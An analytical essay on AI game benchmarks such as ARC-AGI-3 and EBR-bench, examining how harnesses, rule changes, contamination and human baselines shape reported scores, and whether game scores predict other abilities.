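At launch, the technical report gave Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. The order of the models means little, since the launch-day figures in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* put Gemini first and Opus third. A model would score roughly 0.50% if it completed the first level of one game in ten and nothing else. The next models did no better, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Opus 4.7 at 0.18% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

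ARC Prize's *Results* shows that scores rose quickly. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. GPT-6 reached 99.95% in September, and GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November.

Part of the jump comes from a change of harness. In July, OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% by keeping the model's reasoning and compacting the history. The official harness instead dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. ARC Prize responded that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

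By September, ARC Prize was publishing two scores, one from each of two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long histories with the provider's own tools. The table combines scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize results page, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's December announcement.

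| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

(The results page doesn't name the harness for Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but it is presumably the adapter.)

Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the Standard harness and trails it by 2 with the adapter. The Standard score depends heavily on how well a model chooses what to write down. The adapter score is closer to what a customer would get from the company's own product, but it is now of little use for ranking these models because they all score near the maximum.

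GPT-6 Astra's scores depended heavily on the harness. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every reasoning setting, even with reasoning switched off. With the Standard harness, it scored 62.7% at the highest setting, 17.5% at the low setting and 35.2% with no reasoning. Oddly, it did better with no reasoning than with a little, perhaps because it then does more of its thinking in the visible notes, which the harness keeps.

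With the adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games. Astra wrote its notes in a compact code of its own, recording where objects were and which moves to make next. Its best-scoring run, however, cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per attempt, before bonuses.

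It is less clear why the early models did so badly. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt the logic of five public games using short strings of text instead of grids. People had needed fewer steps than the models on the grid versions, but they didn't on the text versions, which suggests that spatial perception caused part of the original gap. But the text versions weren't exact copies, because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial.

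*ARC-AGI-3* argues that reading the grid wasn't the obstacle. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on the same frames when it used a harness from Duke University. However, that harness let the model run Python code on its history, and code can find an object in a grid without the model recognising it. The result shows that the frames contain enough information, but not that Opus could read them unaided.

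### Strands and its 99.95%

In September 2026, Strands Agents, which offers an open-source toolkit for building agents, announced that Claude Opus 5 had completed every level of ARC-AGI-3 and scored 99.95% with the Strands harness. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* compares this with the model's official score of 30.16%. GPT-6's official score also happens to be 99.95%, so the two results are easy to confuse.

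The Strands results and the official scores come from different games. Strands used 25 games, the size of the public set, and *Schema* (2026) notes that the hidden games aren't released for general academic use. The official scores come from 55 of those hidden games, which are harder.

The Strands harness writes the current grid to a text file and adds it to a log of the whole game. Opus 5 can search the log and run scripts it writes itself. The model then saves a list of moves, which the harness carries out before calling it again. Over the 25 games, Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts.

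Strands emphasises that its agent needed no screenshots. This is less remarkable than it would be in Pokémon, because an ARC-AGI-3 game already consists of a grid of numbers. OpenAI says that its tests also give models a text version of each frame. Text helps in one way, because it states the exact colour of every cell.

GPT-5.6 Sol's official scores, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones, allow a rough estimate of how much of the 70-point gap is due to the harness. If Opus 5 also scored 1.7 times as high on the public games, it would get about 51% there without Strands' harness, and the harness would add 49 points rather than 70. That ratio may not hold for Opus 5, so the only reliable way to find out is to run it on the public games with the Standard harness. Nvidia's 100% with Opus 5 needs the same correction, because the 30% usually quoted beside it comes from the hidden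 games.

Another weakness of scores on the public games is that the solutions are public too. ARC Prize has released 342 recordings of people playing them and a program that scores 100% by replaying human moves. ARC Prize never includes public-set scores in its official ranking. Its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* accepts them, but developers report their own scores and the foundation generally doesn't verify them. Strands published its code, so anyone can check whether the harness contains solutions, but outsiders can't check what Opus 5 saw in training.

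The Strands result is good evidence that a strong model with a log and a code interpreter can finish these 25 games. It is much weaker evidence of how such a model would do on unfamiliar games, and the official scores measure something different. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with PRO-LONG, the research harness that Strands based its own on, and treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a notepad.

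### Playing the same game again

The official scores are for first attempts. Agno's *ARC-AGI-Arcade* lets an agent play the public games "cold", without prior knowledge, or "warm", with what it learned in earlier runs. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all 183 levels in each of two warm runs, using 7,891 actions in one and 7,189 in the other. Both runs scored 100%, even though one used 9% fewer actions. Neither score can be fairly compared with the human baseline, which comes from people who had never seen the games.

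EBR-bench is designed to measure learning through practice. In its game, Earthborne Rangers, the player builds a deck of 24 cards and explores a wilderness. Most harm takes the form of *fatigue*, which removes cards from the deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. A player who ignores a hostile animal to chase an objective may therefore lose useful cards and time.

The test covers the first five days of the game's campaign and has 21 objectives that the model must discover. A model normally plays these five days ten times. The model is told that only the last two playthroughs count, and its score is the better of the two. It can use the earlier ones to experiment and take notes. The harness compacts the history several times per playthrough, so most lessons remain available only if the model puts them in a summary or its notes.

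In the first results, which Epoch AI published in July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored about the same after 30 playthroughs as at the beginning. Models had improved over the previous year, but only because newer ones started with higher scores.

The models made two kinds of mistake. They managed fatigue badly: GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost an average of 2.1 cards per round, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. They also tried too few decks, even though the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. Epoch AI counted 32 basic types of deck, and the models it tested used their most-used type in at least half of the practice playthroughs.

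To test whether the models mainly lacked good lessons, Epoch AI gave them a strategy guide with an experienced player's advice. They completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, so much of the problem seemed to be carrying out a strategy rather than finding one. But the small gain was also partly due to the guide itself, since a later version by Epoch AI, with a recommended deck and step-by-step instructions, helped more.

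### Measuring what practice adds

A high score doesn't prove that a model has learned anything, because the model may have played well from the start. Comparing its first two playthroughs with its last two wouldn't settle this either. The early ones don't count, so the model may use them for experiments that lower its score.

Epoch AI therefore runs a second test in which the model starts afresh, plays only twice and has to score as high as possible immediately. The *learning score* is the result after ten playthroughs minus the result after two. Each result is the better of two playthroughs, so luck should affect both about equally.

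In July, learning scores were negative or too close to zero to count as improvement. By October, in one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models completed two or three more. The models' weights don't change between playthroughs, so the gains must come from notes, summaries and whatever else remains in the context window. It isn't possible to tell from this comparison how much each contributes.

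Overall scores also rose. Epoch AI says that since GPT-6 Astra's release, leading models have scored above the median person on average and occasionally matched the best one. Those scores measure how well the models play, whereas Opus 5.5's five objectives are evidence of learning.

### Fifteen people and a changing test

The human comparison comes from 15 people with varying experience of the game, whom Epoch AI recruited through its staff's personal and professional networks in July and August 2026. They earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, plus a bonus for high scores. They played on the same game engine, through a text interface with a few aids such as colour-coded keywords. They had ten playthroughs but could stop early if they announced beforehand which two would count.

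These conditions are unusually close to the models', but "the median person" is still a vague standard. Two people dropped out, leaving 13. Even if those 13 had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the median would run from the third-lowest score to the third-highest. But they were friends and colleagues of people who design board-game tests, so they may well be better at board games than most.

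Learning is harder to compare because a person can't forget the game and start again. Epoch AI instead measures human learning by comparing each person's first two playthroughs with the two that count. This could make people look like better learners than they are if they took the first two less seriously, but Epoch AI read the players' game records and found no sign of that.

Until after 21 August, the models' prompt also explained less clearly than the human instructions that players have to discover the 21 objectives themselves. Older models may have scored lower partly because the prompt didn't make clear what they were supposed to look for.

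Giving every model the same settings can also be unfair. In August, Epoch AI compared compaction at 250,000 tokens with compaction at about 90% of each model's context window.

| Model | Score with compaction at 250,000 tokens, compared with the higher limit |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.3 points higher |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.3 points higher |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.4 points higher |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4 points higher |
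| Claude Fable 5 | 11.9 points lower |

Switching both GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 from the higher limit to the lower one would move their relative scores by 25 points, more than five objectives' worth. Applying either limit to both models would look neutral but would seriously disadvantage one of them.

Epoch AI's higher limit for the Fable models is consistent with these results, but the group no longer tests new models at both limits. If a future model also needs the higher limit, its score will be too low, and people may not notice.

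### An outside audit

Epoch AI also hired Generality Labs to audit the benchmark. According to Epoch AI, the auditors praised the game but were less convinced by it as a test of learning. They said it "frustrates and weakens itself" by failing to bring out what models can do. They also found a bug in the game engine, which Epoch AI fixed on 27 August, after the human test had ended. The human players therefore had the bug too, and Epoch AI doesn't say whether it affected their scores.

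| The auditors' suggestion | Epoch AI's reply |
|---|---|
| Test models without notes or compaction | Partly adopted, through the comparison between two and ten playthroughs |
| Make models reorganise their notes regularly | Declined, because keeping notes in order is part of the ability |
| Allow many more playthroughs | Tried 18, then stopped because they added a lot of cost and little improvement |
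| Warn models before compaction | Declined, because coping with compaction is part of the ability |
| Use one compaction method for all models | Declined, because customers use each company's own method |

Epoch AI's replies are consistent if the test is meant to show how well a model learns with little help. An employer who has to remind an agent to tidy its notes is doing part of the agent's job. But Epoch AI accepts that the test probably doesn't measure the most that models can learn. The flat results from July show that those models didn't improve under these conditions, though they might have with a different way of storing lessons.

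### The banned card

GPT-6 Astra scored much higher when it exploited an overpowered card that let it avoid much of the fatigue management. Epoch AI banned the card in September because it didn't want the result to depend on whether a model found "one weird trick".

However, finding a trick like that is part of learning a game. Earlier models had used the same card but had not found the trick. Astra found it, as the best human player had, and the ban removed the evidence of this from the main score.

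The ban also made the comparison with people less fair. The human test ended more than a month before the ban, so the best human score comes from a version of the game that still had the card, and models now have to match that score without the card. Epoch AI found that the ban made no significant difference to the scores of several other leading models, but it doesn't report a similar check for people. The median person may never have relied on the card, in which case the comparison with the median would still be fair.

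Banning the card is a sensible way to test fatigue management, and game designers often weaken overpowered cards for much the same reason. But the ban makes the test fairer only if everyone in the comparison plays by the new rule. Epoch AI also plans to run new models with the card allowed, and publishing those scores next to the main ones would let readers compare them with the human results. Deciding in advance which kinds of strategy justify a ban would also help. Otherwise, the next model that finds a clever solution may lose credit for it while weaker models keep their scores.

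### How novelty wears off

A secret game can still become less novel to a model that trains on similar games. The earlier ARC tests used static puzzles, and *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company could prepare a model for them without seeing the hidden ones. The model generates similar puzzles, solves them, checks the answers automatically and trains on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After millions of examples, a hidden puzzle is likely to resemble one the model has trained on.

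According to the report, this probably happened, intentionally or not. In one test, Gemini 3 correctly used ARC's number code for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC. This shows that the model had seen ARC material, which is all over the internet, but it does not show that anyone had trained the model on millions of imitations.

Companies could do the same with games, since models can now write small games. The format of ARC-AGI-3 was public before any model scored above 1%. The rise to 100% may reflect better general reasoning, practice on similar games, or both. Official scores can't show which, because companies don't disclose everything they train on.

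Hidden games prevent a model from memorising the exact solutions, as ARC Prize points out. They also expose a harness that works only on the games its developers have seen. The Duke harness, whose developers had worked from just three public games, raised Opus 4.6's score to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0.0% on another.

Developers can still prepare a system for a whole genre of unseen games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry built for this kind of game. The agent tests its guesses about the rules with short series of actions, then records which guesses it has confirmed or ruled out. It ran an openly available model on a single graphics card without internet access and reached 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. Nobody trained the model on the test games, but one of the selected submissions used weights trained by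 reinforcement learning. *ARC-AGI-3* defines overfitting to also include building a system for these games in general, so such entries don't appear in the official ranking of general models.

Hidden games also become less secret with use, because when ARC Prize tests a model through a company's online service, the games pass through that company's servers. The contest avoids this by running entries offline. Outside researchers can't repeat the official tests, however, because they don't have access to the hidden games. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release a successor, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027.

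EBR-bench relies on Earthborne Rangers being obscure, but anyone can buy the game. In July, Epoch AI thought it plausible that focused training would raise scores and assumed that companies hadn't made such training a priority. A company that trained on the game could raise its model's overall score without making the model better at learning.

The learning score is harder to raise this way. A model that already knew the game would also do well in the test with only two playthroughs, so the difference between the two results would probably shrink. Training on the game is therefore a less likely explanation for Opus 5.5's five extra objectives than for a high overall score. A company could still train its models to keep better notes in long games, but that would improve the ability EBR-bench is meant to measure.

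## Whether game scores predict other abilities

Epoch AI meant EBR-bench to be a proxy for learning on the job. At launch, it argued that figuring something out from scratch is much the same activity in a board game, a new job or a new area of science. That is plausible, but it doesn't prove that a model good at one will be good at the others. Researchers can test this by checking whether models that score well on games also score well on other long tasks, or by training a model on a game and seeing whether it gets better at anything else.

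These checks can give different results. Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so two scores can rise together even if practising one task does nothing for the other. A buyer who wants to predict how a model will do at work mainly needs the scores to be correlated. Transfer from training becomes important once companies train their models on the game, because a higher score then indicates better performance on other tasks only if the training helps there too.

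### Two numbers for a whole scorecard

Language models' scores on most tests are surprisingly closely correlated. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected published scores and found that they could predict most of them from two numbers per model. One number tracks general capability, and the other separates models that are relatively better at coding and long documents from those that are relatively better at web search and competition mathematics. After rescaling the scores, their method predicts a model's score on a benchmark by multiplying each of the model's numbers by a corresponding weight for that benchmark, then adding both results to the benchmark's average.

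An earlier version of this collection covered 83 models and 49 benchmarks, and two dimensions explained over 90% of the variation in the scores. That figure rests on less data than those counts suggest. In the current version, with 84 models and 133 benchmarks, only 23.3% of the possible scores exist, and the researchers could calculate the share of variation explained only for small blocks without gaps. One block has 13 benchmarks and six models, and another has four benchmarks and 42 models. Two dimensions will explain much of the variation in blocks this small whatever the scores are. Better evidence comes from a test in which the researchers hid half of each model's scores and predicted them from the rest, with a typical error of 4.6 points.

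Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that a test with predictable scores can still be worth running because it can show where a model fails. The Pokémon streams were useful in this way, regardless of what their scores correlate with.

### Are Pokémon battles different?

Karten and colleagues added the battle scores of 16 language models from the PokéAgent contest's battling track to the earlier collection. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The highest correlation between battles and any benchmark was 0.77, and the average, ignoring minus signs, was 0.45. The two dimensions captured 27% of the variation in battle scores, compared with 91% of the variation in standard benchmark scores. The researchers conclude that battling is "nearly orthogonal" (almost unrelated)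 to standard tests.

These numbers look more like a moderate relationship. Capturing 27% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52 (the square root of 0.27), or an angle of 59 degrees, where orthogonal means 90. Many researchers would call a correlation of 0.77 strong, but it is the highest of 49, so it probably overstates the relationship.

With only 16 models, the data are compatible with anything from a weak relationship between battle and benchmark scores to a fairly strong one. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.45 runs from just below zero to almost 0.8. Even if battle scores were unrelated to benchmark scores, chance would produce an average correlation of about 0.2, ignoring sign, and more if some models lacked scores on some benchmarks. Fitting two unrelated dimensions to 16 scores would also explain about 13% of the variation by chance.

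The comparison between 27% and 91% is also unfair, because the method chooses the dimensions that best fit the standard benchmarks, which puts a test added afterwards at a disadvantage. A fairer comparison would leave out each standard benchmark in turn and measure how much of its variation the remaining ones capture.

All the models played with a harness, which may have changed their order. The harness that searches ahead, for example, made the tiny Gemma3-1B much stronger. If a harness handles part of the task for every model, the models differ less and luck affects their ranking more. Time limits could matter too. Karten and colleagues report that several models with top scores elsewhere "collapse in battles", but slow models also lost contest battles by running out of time.

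The analysis covers only battles, so it provides no evidence of how well a model would play the full adventure, where it also has to find its way and keep useful notes.

### A new ability, a peculiar skill or noise

If a game's scores correlate weakly with scores on other benchmarks, the game may measure an ability the others miss, but it may also measure a skill that is useful only in that game, or mostly luck. A ranking of models by coin flips would also be unrelated to every benchmark, so a low correlation isn't valuable in itself.

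Repeated runs can show how much scores depend on luck. A test's *reliability* is the correlation between the scores from two sets of runs by the same models. The observed correlation between two tests is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.9, researchers will observe about 0.59. Researchers can't estimate reliability from a single Pokémon playthrough per model.

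To tell whether a model has gained a new ability or a skill specific to one game, testers need another game that requires the same ability under different rules. GPT-6 Astra's score on EBR-bench jumped suddenly because the model exploited one overpowered card, so the gain was at least partly specific to that game. On a general index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, Astra scored 61 points, the same as the older GPT-5.6 Sol (Willison, 2026).

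But one card in a board game can't explain Astra's large leads over Sol in other games. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) had both play Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers resources and descends through nine floors. With the same harness and the most reasoning, Sol averaged 15.8% of the maximum reward over five runs, while Astra reached 51.4% in its only run. Astra also scored far higher than Sol on ARC-AGI-3, even with the less helpful of the two harnesses.

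Astra's lead appeared in several different games but not in the general index. This could be because the games share an ability that the index doesn't measure, or because OpenAI trained Astra on more games. Astra beat Sol by only 2 points on Artificial Analysis's index for coding agents, so whatever improved its play seems to have helped much less with programming. However, these results compare only two models from one company.

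Epoch AI makes a similar comparison for more models. It plots EBR-bench scores against its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number, and adds a line showing the EBR-bench score the index predicts. Models above the line play better than their general capability suggests.

A model's distance from that line can also come from changes to the test. Until 27 July 2026, a model's score was its average over the last fifth of its playthroughs. Since then, it has been the better of the last two, which tends to be higher. Epoch AI hasn't retested all the older models, so some of their scores may be too low. Older models' scores also come from only one to three runs, while newer models get five or ten. For predicting learning on the job, EBR-bench's learning score is more relevant than its overall score, but testers would need to compare it with how much models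 improve when they repeat a practical task.

### Games and other tests in 2025

An older but more detailed study, *lmgame-Bench* (May 2025), compared eight models on five games and 20 other benchmarks. The models included o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since replaced. Scores on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, correlated strongly with scores in mathematics and coding. The courtroom game Ace Attorney correlated strongly with a language test, and Tetris with pattern-recognition puzzles.

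With eight models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Comparing five games with 20 benchmarks gives 100 correlations, so about five would be significant by chance even if game scores and benchmark scores were unrelated.

The researchers also predicted each game's ranking from the models' scores in language, physics, vision, mathematics and coding. In four games, the predictions had correlations of between 0.83 and 0.93 with the real rankings, but a formula with five weights and a constant can fit eight models well by chance. Five meaningless predictors would typically reach a correlation of around 0.8, or somewhat less if the weights can't be negative, and none of the published weights are negative. In the other two games, Super Mario Bros. and 2048, the correlation was at most 0.30.

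Part of each score also came from the harness. Most models scored zero in Sokoban without it, and scores that are all zero can't correlate with anything. The harness gave models the positions of the boxes as text, along with lessons written by o3, one of the models being compared.

Even a reliable correlation might only reflect general capability. Suppose a game and a long practical task each have a correlation of 0.8 with general capability. That alone would give them a correlation of 0.64 with each other (0.8 × 0.8). If researchers observed 0.7, the *partial correlation*, which removes the effect of general capability, would be (0.7 − 0.64)/(1 − 0.64), or about 0.17. The game score would therefore add little to a prediction based on a general index.

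### Training on games

*lmgame-Bench* also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on simplified versions of Sokoban and Tetris, then tested it on other tasks. The table shows the model's scores in percent.

| Test | Before training | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, small board | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Tetris, one type of block | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Blocksworld, described in words | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
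| Blocksworld, two-dimensional layout | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD (database queries) | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |
| WebShop (simulated online shopping) | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |

WebShop is the closest to a practical agent task, and the model improved at it after training on either game. On Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, Sokoban training helped a lot when the model had to read a layout but not when it got a description in words, so the model may have become better at reading grids rather than at planning. The WebShop gain could similarly come from practice at answering over several turns in the expected format, since the researchers used the same prompt format for training and testing.

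In September 2026, Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, another small model, on a much broader mixture of 100 games shown as grids of text symbols. The model got better at new rounds of those games, and the researchers then tested it outside them.

| Test | Before | After | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym (short reasoning problems) | 56.0% | 63.5% | +6.6 to +8.3 |
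| MathArena (competition mathematics) | 78.6% | 78.4% | −2.5 to +2.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 9.6% | 7.2% | −4.8 to 0.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro, 576 tasks (harder software work) | 8.0% | 8.9% | −1.6 to +3.3 |

Training on games clearly helped with short reasoning problems. Models trained on games scored 63.5%, slightly more than the 62.3% for models trained on mathematics. That lead is uncertain because each kind of training had only one run, and the models trained on mathematics scored higher when they had to give shorter answers. Some of the improvement may also come from finishing more answers within the length limit, since the share of answers that hit the limit fell from 22.6% to 6.5% after training.

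The model worked as an agent only in the software tasks, where it took up to 50 turns and showed no clear gain. This doesn't rule out transfer to practical work. The starting model solved fewer than one task in ten, so it may have lacked the programming skill to benefit from better planning. The training games were also short, at most 512 steps.

*Stratagem* (2026) offers a possible reason why game training helps unevenly. If a model learns only from winning and losing, training strengthens tricks for that game along with reasoning that is useful elsewhere. *Stratagem* therefore adds rewards for abstract reasoning and for reasoning that develops during the game. Its models improved on tests of mathematics, general reasoning and programming, especially competition mathematics. But those rewards encourage general reasoning directly, so the gains are harder to attribute to the games. A useful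 control would give the same rewards for reasoning about something other than a game.

### A study that could settle it

None of these studies compares long games with long practical tasks across many models. A better study would give the same models several of each. The games might be Pokémon with a shuffled map, Slay the Spire and Earthborne Rangers, and the practical tasks might include building software and researching a long report. Every model would use the same harness throughout and repeat each task several times.

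The study would need nearly 60 models, far more than 16, to estimate a correlation of 0.5 to within about 0.2. They should preferably come from many companies, because models from the same family tend to resemble one another. Running each model five times on each of four games and four practical tasks would take about 2,300 runs. If each run cost the $73.50 that Hu paid for 2,000 turns of FireRed, the total would be about $170,000. Repeating part of the study with another harness would show whether the first harness had favoured some models.

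The most important result would be whether game scores predict performance on the practical tasks better than a general index does. If they add no predictive power to the index, a few short tests could replace the games. If game scores correlate with one another but not with performance on the practical tasks, they probably measure skill at games.

To test transfer, the researchers could train several copies of one model on games and several others on non-game material, using the same amount of computing, then give them all the long practical tasks. The starting model should already succeed at perhaps a third of these tasks, so that its success rate can rise or fall with training.
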